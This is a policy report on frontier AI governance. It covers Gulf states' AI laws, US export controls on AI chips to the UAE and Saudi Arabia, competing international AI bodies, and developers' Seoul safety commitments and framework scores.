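Gulf states also own stakes in frontier AI companies through their investment funds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. MGX is also helping to pay for a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France. Because the funds have a financial interest in how fast these companies grow, their governments could be less keen on a standard that delays releases.

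### Few binding rules of their own

The UAE has no general AI law. Its 2024 charter on developing and using AI lists principles such as safety, privacy and human oversight but sets no penalties. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, has had a binding regulation since 2023 on AI systems that process personal data. The regulation requires notices to users and extra safeguards for high-risk processing. The UAE government has generally avoided hard rules for fear of discouraging investors. In 2025 it created a cabinet office that is meant to have an AI system recommend changes to legislation.

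In Saudi Arabia, as in the UAE, the binding law covers personal data. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) also has a set of voluntary AI ethics principles, which sort systems into risk levels and advise against the worst uses. Organisations can earn badges for following them.

The more original Saudi idea is the draft Global AI Hub Law, which the country's communications regulator published for comment in April 2025. It would let foreign law apply inside data centres on Saudi soil, and it describes three arrangements:

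- In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use, with privileges similar to those of an embassy.
- In an extended hub, a company would operate the data centre under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider would serve foreign customers, and the courts of a designated foreign state could issue orders about those customers' data.

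The purpose is commercial. A European bank might store its records in Riyadh if a European court still had authority over them. In principle, an extended hub could also bring in a frontier AI standard. If the foreign state required certain security for model weights, the operator would have to provide it in Saudi Arabia too. The draft would not set such a standard by itself, and a hub under US federal law would bring in very little, since Congress has passed no law on frontier models.

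Neither country has a capability threshold, a duty to test models for help with weapons, a required level of security for model weights or a deadline for reporting a serious AI incident. This is normal outside the largest jurisdictions. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Where duties existed, they mostly fell on companies that use or sell AI systems.

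One defence of this is that a rule on frontier training would apply to nobody in a country without a frontier developer. But that defence weakens as the data centres fill up, because an American company could soon train or run a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, in a building the UAE would physically control.

### A chip licence as a standard

Under US export law, a company may need a licence to send advanced AI chips abroad, and the government can attach conditions to that licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has used these conditions to set terms for data centres in other countries.

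1. The exporter, such as Nvidia or a cloud company equipping its own site, applies to BIS. It names the chips, the site, the operator and the expected users.
2. BIS consults other departments and either refuses or grants a licence with conditions. These typically cover the security of the building and its network, who may use the chips, equipment from Chinese suppliers, and reports to the US government.
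3. The exporter writes the conditions into its contract with the data-centre operator. The operator then passes the relevant ones on to its own customers.
4. The operator keeps records of chips and users, which the exporter or an outside auditor checks. US officials may also inspect the site.
5. If the operator breaks a condition, the exporter can stop supplying it and claim under the contract. BIS can revoke the licence, refuse new ones, impose fines or put the operator on its Entity List of foreign organisations that face special restrictions.

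Voluntary standards lack the last two steps unless someone adds them. US law keeps individual licences confidential, so an operator in another country cannot look up the conditions to comply with them.

Some licence conditions are public. Axios reported in December 2024 that a licence for a Microsoft site in the UAE barred access by people working for any organisation headquartered in China. The best published wording covers chips sold to China itself. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026), since January 2026 BIS has considered these sales case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that it checks its customers and guards against unauthorised remote access. A third party in the United States must also test the chips, but these tests do not cover the models that run on them.

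In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule included baseline security obligations for approved data centres, which were to apply from January 2026, and new controls on the weights of closed models. Because the rule was published, any operator could have adopted its requirements. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly because allies and industry had objected, and individual deals took its place.

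#### Microsoft and G42

The model for those deals dates from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Members of Congress had accused G42 of links to Chinese companies that work with China's armed forces, so Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, which they drafted in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments.

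G42 agreed to follow rules on security, export controls, customer vetting and responsible use of AI, and it was already removing Chinese hardware from its systems. Microsoft said it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Arbitration there avoids the Emirati courts, and Microsoft could pursue G42's assets in many countries if it won.

Microsoft's role as supervisor is a weak point in the arrangement. The company owns part of G42, sells it services and wants more licences for its own Emirati data centres. It therefore has good reason to prevent a scandal, but also some reason not to report a minor breach. An independent auditor required to report to both governments would be more reliable.

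#### Chips promised and chips licensed

The agreements since 2025 have involved far more chips, though some of the reported numbers are plans and others are permissions. In the table, "A100 equivalents" express newer chips as the number of Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, with the same performance. The GB300 is a much faster Nvidia product from 2025, so GB300 counts are not comparable with the A100 figures.

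| Date | Recipient | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | 21,500 A100 equivalents | Licensed and, by Microsoft's account, delivered |
| May 2025 | US companies and G42 in the UAE | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Preliminary plan, as news agencies reported it |
| May 2025 | Humain | 18,000 GB300s, with several hundred thousand chips to follow | Commercial announcement |
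| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | 60,400 A100 equivalents | Licensed |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent each | Licensed, subject to security and reporting conditions |

The first licences for G42 and Humain came six months after the announcements and covered a small part of the promised volume. Neither government publishes a running total of deliveries, so the companies' own statements are the main evidence of what has arrived.

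In its report *U.S. AI Statecraft*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the Gulf deals as a possible way to build governance terms into infrastructure. It also warns that gaps in oversight could leave the projects American in name only. That warning seems right for frontier safety in particular. Conditions attached to the chips can make it harder to steal model weights from a data centre, which is one of the things a frontier standard would have to cover, but they do not require anyone to evaluate the model.

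#### Licence-free chips for the UAE

In July 2026 the United States gave up much of this mechanism for the UAE. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the Emirati government and approved companies could now obtain advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, Core42 and US firms operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, reported that the UAE had become the first Arab state in A:5, a group of trusted countries in US export law.

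These companies do not need a licence, so BIS cannot impose conditions through one. Any conditions must now come from the terms of their approval, from contracts such as Microsoft's or from general export rules. BIS can presumably withdraw an approval, but that would be a drastic response to a late audit or a badly kept log.

The decision also drew criticism because it benefited MGX, a UAE investment fund. CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that BIS had promised to "favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving MGX. The fund had earlier made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about possible security risks. Whatever the reasons for the promise, other countries are less likely to accept American chip conditions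 as a neutral standard if they suspect that a buyer can get better treatment by doing business with the president's family.

Saudi Arabia did not receive the same upgrade and remains dependent on licences.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, US chip controls had a large gap because a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover computing power provided over a network.

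BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows the gap. Companies now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere, so the UAE's trusted status does not exempt those located there. BIS decides on applications case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

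BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, on chips that calculate about as fast as the H100. On 760 of those chips, the same training would take five months, and training a model at California's threshold would take more than twelve years. The limit is therefore low enough to catch projects much smaller than frontier training.

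Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit can apply across several data centres if they are linked and work as one system. The limit also covers later changes of use, so a Gulf operator that bought its chips for local customers may need a licence if it starts renting them to a Chinese group. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, which is understandable given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

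BIS says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may penalise them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The UAE's status was upgraded only four months earlier, so it has a strong incentive to make its data centres comply. The rule requires operators to investigate who owns their customers, and Emirati companies will do much of that work, using an American definition of a Chinese company.

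The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its separate export category for model weights. American law now restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power in Abu Dhabi more tightly, but it no longer has a specific licence category for model weights stored there.

### A US model served from Abu Dhabi

Suppose a Californian developer runs a closed frontier model on chips that Core42 owns in Abu Dhabi. A logistics company in Dubai wants to use the model over the internet. The company is registered in the UAE and all its staff work there, but its parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen.

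A developer's own terms may determine whether a Chinese-owned subsidiary in the Gulf can use its models. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than half owned by groups from China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies are based. Another developer might accept them as customers.

If so, US export law comes next. Core42 needed no licence to buy the chips for general use. If the logistics company wanted its own chips, the exporter would need a licence. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement covers companies with an ultimate parent in China. Access through the internet falls under the November rule, where the number of chips used matters. A few thousand questions a day about freight routes would occupy a handful of chips, far below the limit. If the parent company used the same account to run a large service on hundreds of chips, the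 supply could require a licence.

The rule is less clear about answers from a model than about rented chips. The text covers direct and indirect access to computing power, and BIS mentions running advanced models as well as training them, so a cautious operator would count model answers as well as rented chips. Core42 would also have to monitor its other Chinese-owned customers, since the rule uses an aggregate measure.

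The US government could also cut off the customer by restricting the model. An order like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026 would stop the service in Dubai regardless of who owned the customer.

California's SB 53 applies to a frontier AI developer even if it rents its chips in Abu Dhabi, but does not require the developer to vet its customers.

Emirati law governs how the logistics company handles personal data and punishes the company if it uses the model for hacking, but it does not require a safety evaluation of the model. Chinese law adds few requirements as long as the company uses the model internally in Dubai. If the parent offered the model's answers to the public in mainland China, the registration rules would apply. Chinese rules on exporting personal data could also apply if the parent sent customer records to Abu Dhabi.

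American rules decide whether the company gets access, and Emirati staff carry out most of the checks. These checks cover who owns the customer and how many chips it uses. Only the developer has a duty to consider whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and it does so under a safety framework it wrote itself.

### Can the Gulf states bargain?

Many analysts call the UAE and Saudi Arabia swing states that can choose between Washington and Beijing, and can therefore ask both for concessions. Others regard them as rule-takers that must accept American terms because they depend on American chips. There is evidence for both views.

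The UAE's rise in the US export system supports the bargaining view, because a country that needed chips but had nothing to offer in return would hardly have achieved it. In early 2024 members of Congress wanted G42 investigated, but by July 2026 the company could buy Nvidia's chips without a licence. The UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, promised to help fund American data centres as large as its own, and joined US supply-chain initiatives such as Pax Silica. Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department attributed the upgrade to trade, investment and Emirati help against Iran, including during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026.

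The Gulf states have also kept their ties to China. When G42 sold its Chinese investments, they went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. The Emirati telecoms company e& still works with Huawei. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei has opened a cloud region, and a venture fund of the state oil company invested in Zhipu, a Chinese developer that Washington later put on the Entity List. The UAE has rejected American terms before. In December 2021, it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, partly because Washington wanted Huawei removed from the Emirati telecoms network.

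The UAE made the opposite choice on AI chips. G42's chief executive said in late 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The UAE probably chose differently because it could buy good fighter jets from France, whereas Chinese companies could not supply AI chips as good as American ones in comparable numbers. The November rule also shows that the United States sets the terms, since BIS changed the obligations of every large data centre in the Gulf and invited comments only after the rule had taken effect.

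The Gulf states have bargained successfully over how many chips they get, how soon and with how much paperwork. There is little sign that they have shaped what the conditions of supply require, or that they have tried to add any on frontier safety. Their choices can sway the market for AI infrastructure, but they appear to follow security rules that others set. If Washington made a common model evaluation a condition of chip supply, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would probably accept it, as they accepted the rules on Chinese customers. They would have less reason to accept a standard that came only from Beijing.

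CSET warns that China's progress in chips and cloud services may be leaving the United States less time to form partnerships on these terms. If Huawei could supply enough competitive chips to fill a Gulf data centre, Gulf states could credibly threaten to buy Chinese, and Washington might have to drop conditions to keep their business. The July 2026 upgrade suggests that Washington is willing to drop some even without such a threat.

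The Gulf states could also require a recognised evaluation before anyone runs a frontier model on their territory. A country acting alone would hesitate, because developers could move to a neighbour. Acting together would reduce that risk, and the Gulf monarchies could adopt the same rule through their existing joint standards body, the GCC Standardization Organization in Riyadh. American and Chinese developers could still go elsewhere, but few other places offer both several gigawatts of power and the money to build there.

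## Which international bodies want to set the rules, and who belongs to them?

If the Gulf states made a recognised evaluation compulsory, an organisation would have to define it. The standards organisations in Geneva and New York could do this, but slowly. Since 2023, governments have set up several bodies that deal only with AI or its supply chain. The most important are the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance with its scientific panel, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the G7's Hiroshima process, an international network of government testing institutes, and the US-led Pax Silica initiative. None of them can currently force a developer to do anything. WAICO and the testing network could draft a technical standard, while the others discuss policy, collect reports from companies or coordinate trade.

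### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue and the panel in August 2025 to carry out a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. All 193 member states can take part in the Dialogue, as can companies, universities and civil society groups. The Dialogue is a conference and cannot adopt rules. Its first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, included debates on the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. A second will follow in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has not yet provided for a third.

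Before the Geneva session, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to technology) first, while most other groups put safety first. This makes it harder for the UN to write a frontier safety standard, because governments have the votes there and most of them have more pressing priorities.

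The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. Its preliminary report, the source of the figures on computing power at the start of this report, makes no policy recommendations because the chairs feared they would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel is therefore unlikely to propose risk thresholds, but one of its planned briefs will examine how well different governance instruments work, which could help people drafting a standard.

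### Washington, Beijing and the UN's authority

The United States rejects the idea that the UN should govern AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States attended the Geneva session but sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

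China supports a central role for the UN. A Carnegie Endowment paper on China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes describes the UN as the country's traditionally preferred venue for international talks on AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This position places little constraint on Beijing, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind states and China can veto any binding decision of the Security Council. When China wanted an organisation with a budget and a secretariat, it founded one outside the UN system.

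On November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Only member states can negotiate and adopt such a framework. Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor will inherit the deadline, and the Dialogue has only one session scheduled before it.

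A political declaration could be ready in a year. Independent oversight would take longer, because the overseers would need access to unreleased models, and in the United States federal testers get that access only if developers agree. States could negotiate a treaty without Washington or Beijing, but it would not cover most frontier AI. At a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in the autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific. They suggested that the two countries work together on responses to incidents involving open-weight models, or on reports about systemic risks in finance.

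### WAICO

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, listed Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. He writes that it limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it a wide range of functions (Magliveras, 2026). The organisation is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help members build their own skills, encourage open-source development and support the UN's work. WAICO is relevant to a frontier standard because it is also to "align and coordinate"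 members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

WAICO will have a Council of all its members and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The Council can set up working groups, so it could ask one to draft a test for dangerous capabilities. It decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, so China has no veto. Two-thirds of all members must attend for a quorum. With 38 members, that means 26, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted.

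It is less clear whether such a decision would bind the members. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. This seems a generous reading of an agreement written in terms of aligning, coordinating and building consensus. Even if a rule were binding, a government that disliked it could leave with a year's notice. A WAICO standard would more likely be a recommendation that members could write into their own laws or tenders.

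The WAICO agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it. Cao and Sun (2026), reporters for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, wrote on November 9 that China had become the first to do so. At that point, WAICO still needed two more ratifications and had produced no standards. It could begin with only three members, two of which would make a quorum and could take decisions if they agreed.

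Its finances are also unsettled. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts countries into classes. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A developer could therefore help fund a body that coordinates the standards its models must meet. ISO has a similar problem because companies pay their engineers to help draft its standards, but its national committees give rival companies and consumer groups a chance to object.

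#### Which Gulf states signed

Oman is the only Gulf monarchy known to have signed up to WAICO, China's AI cooperation organisation. Its Foreign Ministry confirmed the signature in *Oman joins Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) and said Oman hopes to gain expertise, access to research and a part in shaping international rules. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, published a list of 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list includes Iran, which signed on July 31, but not the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, but it did not name the latest one.

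Some of the experts at the July meeting said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments, and that it lacked Western participants and had few African ones. They were right about the West, but the remark about Africa is harder to understand, since a third of the original signatories were African. The more serious weakness for frontier AI is that China is the only signatory with frontier developers. WAICO could usefully help other members test the Chinese models they download, but it has no way to get access to American ones.

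CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, argues that WAICO attracts states because it may offer them AI capabilities, and that China can look like the steadier partner when American policy changes quickly. The ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 strengthened that argument. But the argument is about who supplies the technology, and a country can want Chinese models without having a view on how to test them.

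### The Hiroshima process

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October its governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven points include testing models before release, protecting their weights, reporting incidents and supporting the development of technical standards. A Friends Group of around fifty governments, including the UAE, backs the process.

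The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire. Developers describe how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. It released the first reports, about twenty, in April 2025. Any developer may take part, including those outside the G7.

The OECD questionnaire gives outsiders several companies' answers to the same questions, which differently organised safety frameworks do not. But the OECD does not check the answers against the models, and a company cannot fail the questionnaire. It standardises reporting without setting rules for how companies act.

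The G7's digital ministers presented an updated version in May 2026. It draws on more data sources and comes with efforts to get more organisations to use the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. Wider use of that classification may be the process's most practical contribution to a global standard, because governments can't add up their incident reports if one counts near misses and another counts only actual damage. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions for this reason.

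Political support is weaker. The following month, the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian, France, did not mention the Hiroshima process, although executives from several AI companies attended the summit and some proposed a standards body of their own.

### The network of testing institutes

The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The network's new name also describes more precisely what a standards committee would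 want from the members.

The network brings together the government staff who test frontier models, and they have already run joint tests. Of the bodies described here, it has the most relevant expertise for drafting a frontier evaluation standard. It has no treaty, voting rules or authority over companies. If the staff agreed on how to measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, they could publish the method and offer it to ISO as a Publicly Available Specification.

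Neither China nor any Gulf state was a founding member. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represented China in international conversations, including those with foreign institutes, and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Some institutions within it, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, can test them. China is also gathering its own partners for testing. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to share evaluation methods and benchmarks for large models. It made the offer at an International Telecommunication Union summit in Geneva, where both American and Chinese engineers were likely to hear it.

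### Pax Silica

Pax Silica concerns the supply of chips, minerals and other materials that AI depends on. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration in which governments promised to work together to secure these supply chains. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, the European Union and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

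Qatar and the UAE, two of the three Gulf states that matter most here, joined it by signing in January 2026. The third, Saudi Arabia, was not among the June entrants and is not known to have signed.

The initiative's plans so far are about logistics. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that verifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speeds them through customs. Panama's ports will try it first. Records of where chips come from could one day help inspectors find large data centres, but the system does not examine models, and no one has proposed that it do so.

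Pax Silica still has some bearing on a frontier standard because the United States could assure its members of continued access to American frontier models if they accepted common security rules or evaluations. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at the July meeting said that many signatories wanted such assurances after the June ban. Some participants also wondered what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or plan.

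### Who belongs to which body

The table also includes the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for policy and research at the OECD, because it is Saudi Arabia's main link to the Western bodies. Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news service, reported that the president of the Saudi AI authority said Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to join, which would mean that neither the UAE nor Qatar had joined by then.

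| | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO agreement | G7, which runs the Hiroshima process | Testing network | Pax Silica | Global Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Not signed | Yes | Founding member | Yes, as leader | Yes |
| China | Yes | Signed and ratified | No | Not a founding member | No | No |
| UAE | Yes | Not among the 37 signatories listed in August 2026 | No, but in the Friends Group | Not a founding member | Signed in January 2026 | Not by February 2026 |
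| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Not among the 37 | No | Not a founding member | No known signature | Joined in February 2026 |
| Qatar | Yes | Not among the 37 | No | Not a founding member | Signed in January 2026 | Not by February 2026 |

### Rival forums or a division of labour?

In the summer of 2026, the G7 summit, the UN Dialogue, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) summit and the Shanghai conference took place within about six weeks. The ITU also launched a commission of heads of state and technology executives, and in November France brought governments and companies together in support of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. People who study these bodies disagree about whether having so many is a problem.

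Critics call it forum shopping when a government takes an issue to the body where it expects the best result and ignores the others. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that this favours powerful states, because they have the resources to staff every forum and to found another when they are losing. Magliveras thinks that AI regulation must be global and that the UN should have taken it on, but he worries that the UN has done so little that newcomers will try to take its place.

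Others see a useful division of labour. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that a loose set of institutions for climate agreements can be more flexible and adaptable than a single comprehensive one. At the July meeting, one speaker applied a similar idea to AI, comparing the UN to an orchestra conductor because it could coordinate existing bodies without doing all the work itself.

The bodies' functions support the second view. The UN panel assesses evidence, the OECD collects company reports, the network works on tests, and Pax Silica deals with supply chains. WAICO will probably mainly provide technology and training to developing countries. These functions overlap surprisingly little, and merging the bodies would not obviously improve any of them.

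The membership of these bodies better supports the critics. The only body in the table that the United States and China share is the UN Dialogue, which does the least technical work. If the bodies differed only in their tasks, we would expect both countries to belong to any that worked on testing or standards, since their companies build nearly all frontier models. Instead, the American testers are in the network, and China backs WAICO.

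Li Qiang proposed WAICO about five months before Washington launched Pax Silica, so the American initiative can at most have hurried WAICO's signing. The privacy professionals' association IAPP nevertheless describes WAICO as an apparent response to Pax Silica.

Smaller countries work with more than one group. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kenya helped found the testing network and also signed in Shanghai. Brazil and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI. Oman took part in the UN Dialogue in Geneva and sent a delegation to Shanghai the following week. These countries may be seeking chips, training and influence, but they also keep some contact between groups whose leading members seldom meet.

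The UAE and Qatar joined the initiative most closely connected with chips, which they need, and stayed out of the Chinese-led organisation. This looks like forum shopping, but it could also be specialisation working as intended, with countries joining bodies for what they do. None of the three Gulf states in the table has joined either of the bodies that could draft a frontier test, which fits their record in the chip negotiations.

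So having many bodies does little harm except in testing, where the people who would have to agree on a method work in separate groups. They could fix this without another organisation, because the United States and China both take part in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. The network could submit a draft there for Chinese engineers to examine and amend, but it would have to publish its methods in enough detail for those engineers to repeat the tests. The network's American member, CAISI, used to publish some of its evaluations, including one of DeepSeek's models, but has stopped.

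## What have companies from the three regions promised alongside governments?

Developers in all three regions have signed one common text on frontier safety, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework that set its own risk thresholds. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, as did one of the two from the Gulf, but none of the three from China did. Companies have since joined governments in two more arrangements, but neither has produced common risk limits.

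### What the signatories promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on May 21, 2024, at the AI summit they hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government highlighted that they included Chinese and Emirati firms. In February 2025, MLex (2025) reported four more signatories: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. The list doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba or any Saudi or Qatari company.

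AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, which has eight numbered promises. A signatory must assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. It must also explain how it chose these thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and say how it will keep risks below them. If it cannot keep risks below the thresholds, it promises "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model.

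Companies may base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. They also promised to take account of international standards, so an ISO text on frontier models would be relevant to all twenty signatories.

Each company promised to report publicly on how it carries out the commitments. It may leave out anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share those details with trusted parties, including its home government, which the text defines as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. OpenAI would therefore share them with the US government, Zhipu with the Chinese government and G42 with the government of the United Arab Emirates, and those governments would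 not have to share the information with each other.

The commitments cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute could fairly say that their own models fall short of that. But every company promised to publish a framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, even if it had no frontier models. The commitments assign no one to check whether companies met that deadline and set no penalty for missing it.

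### Who published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks companies' safety frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, it listed twelve published frameworks and six companies that had published nothing suitable. IBM, for example, had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones.

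| Home of signatory | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | MiniMax, Zhipu, 01.AI |
| Gulf states | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Elsewhere | Cohere (Canada), Naver (South Korea) | Mistral (France), Samsung (South Korea) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic's dates from September 2023. Most of the others, including G42, published theirs in the days before the Paris deadline, though xAI had only a draft until August 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI missed the deadline, which may be excusable because they signed only days before it. Zhipu had nine months to meet the deadline but still had no published framework in mid-2026, and neither did Mistral.

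A company's published framework may not contain everything it promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve published frameworks, from G42 and eight American companies. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. The Seoul text permits other kinds of threshold, so these three may still have kept their promise, but by this count fewer than half of the twenty signatories have stated a level of capability that would make them act.

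### How independent reviewers score the companies

Two reviews cover most of these companies, and they measure different things. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework didn't address it, to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

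The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies more broadly. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. These include frameworks, safety tests, incidents, military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies from A to F.

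| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | No framework | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% in the first review, Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the review's standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A more useful comparison is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Companies could therefore triple the median score by adopting commitments that already exist.

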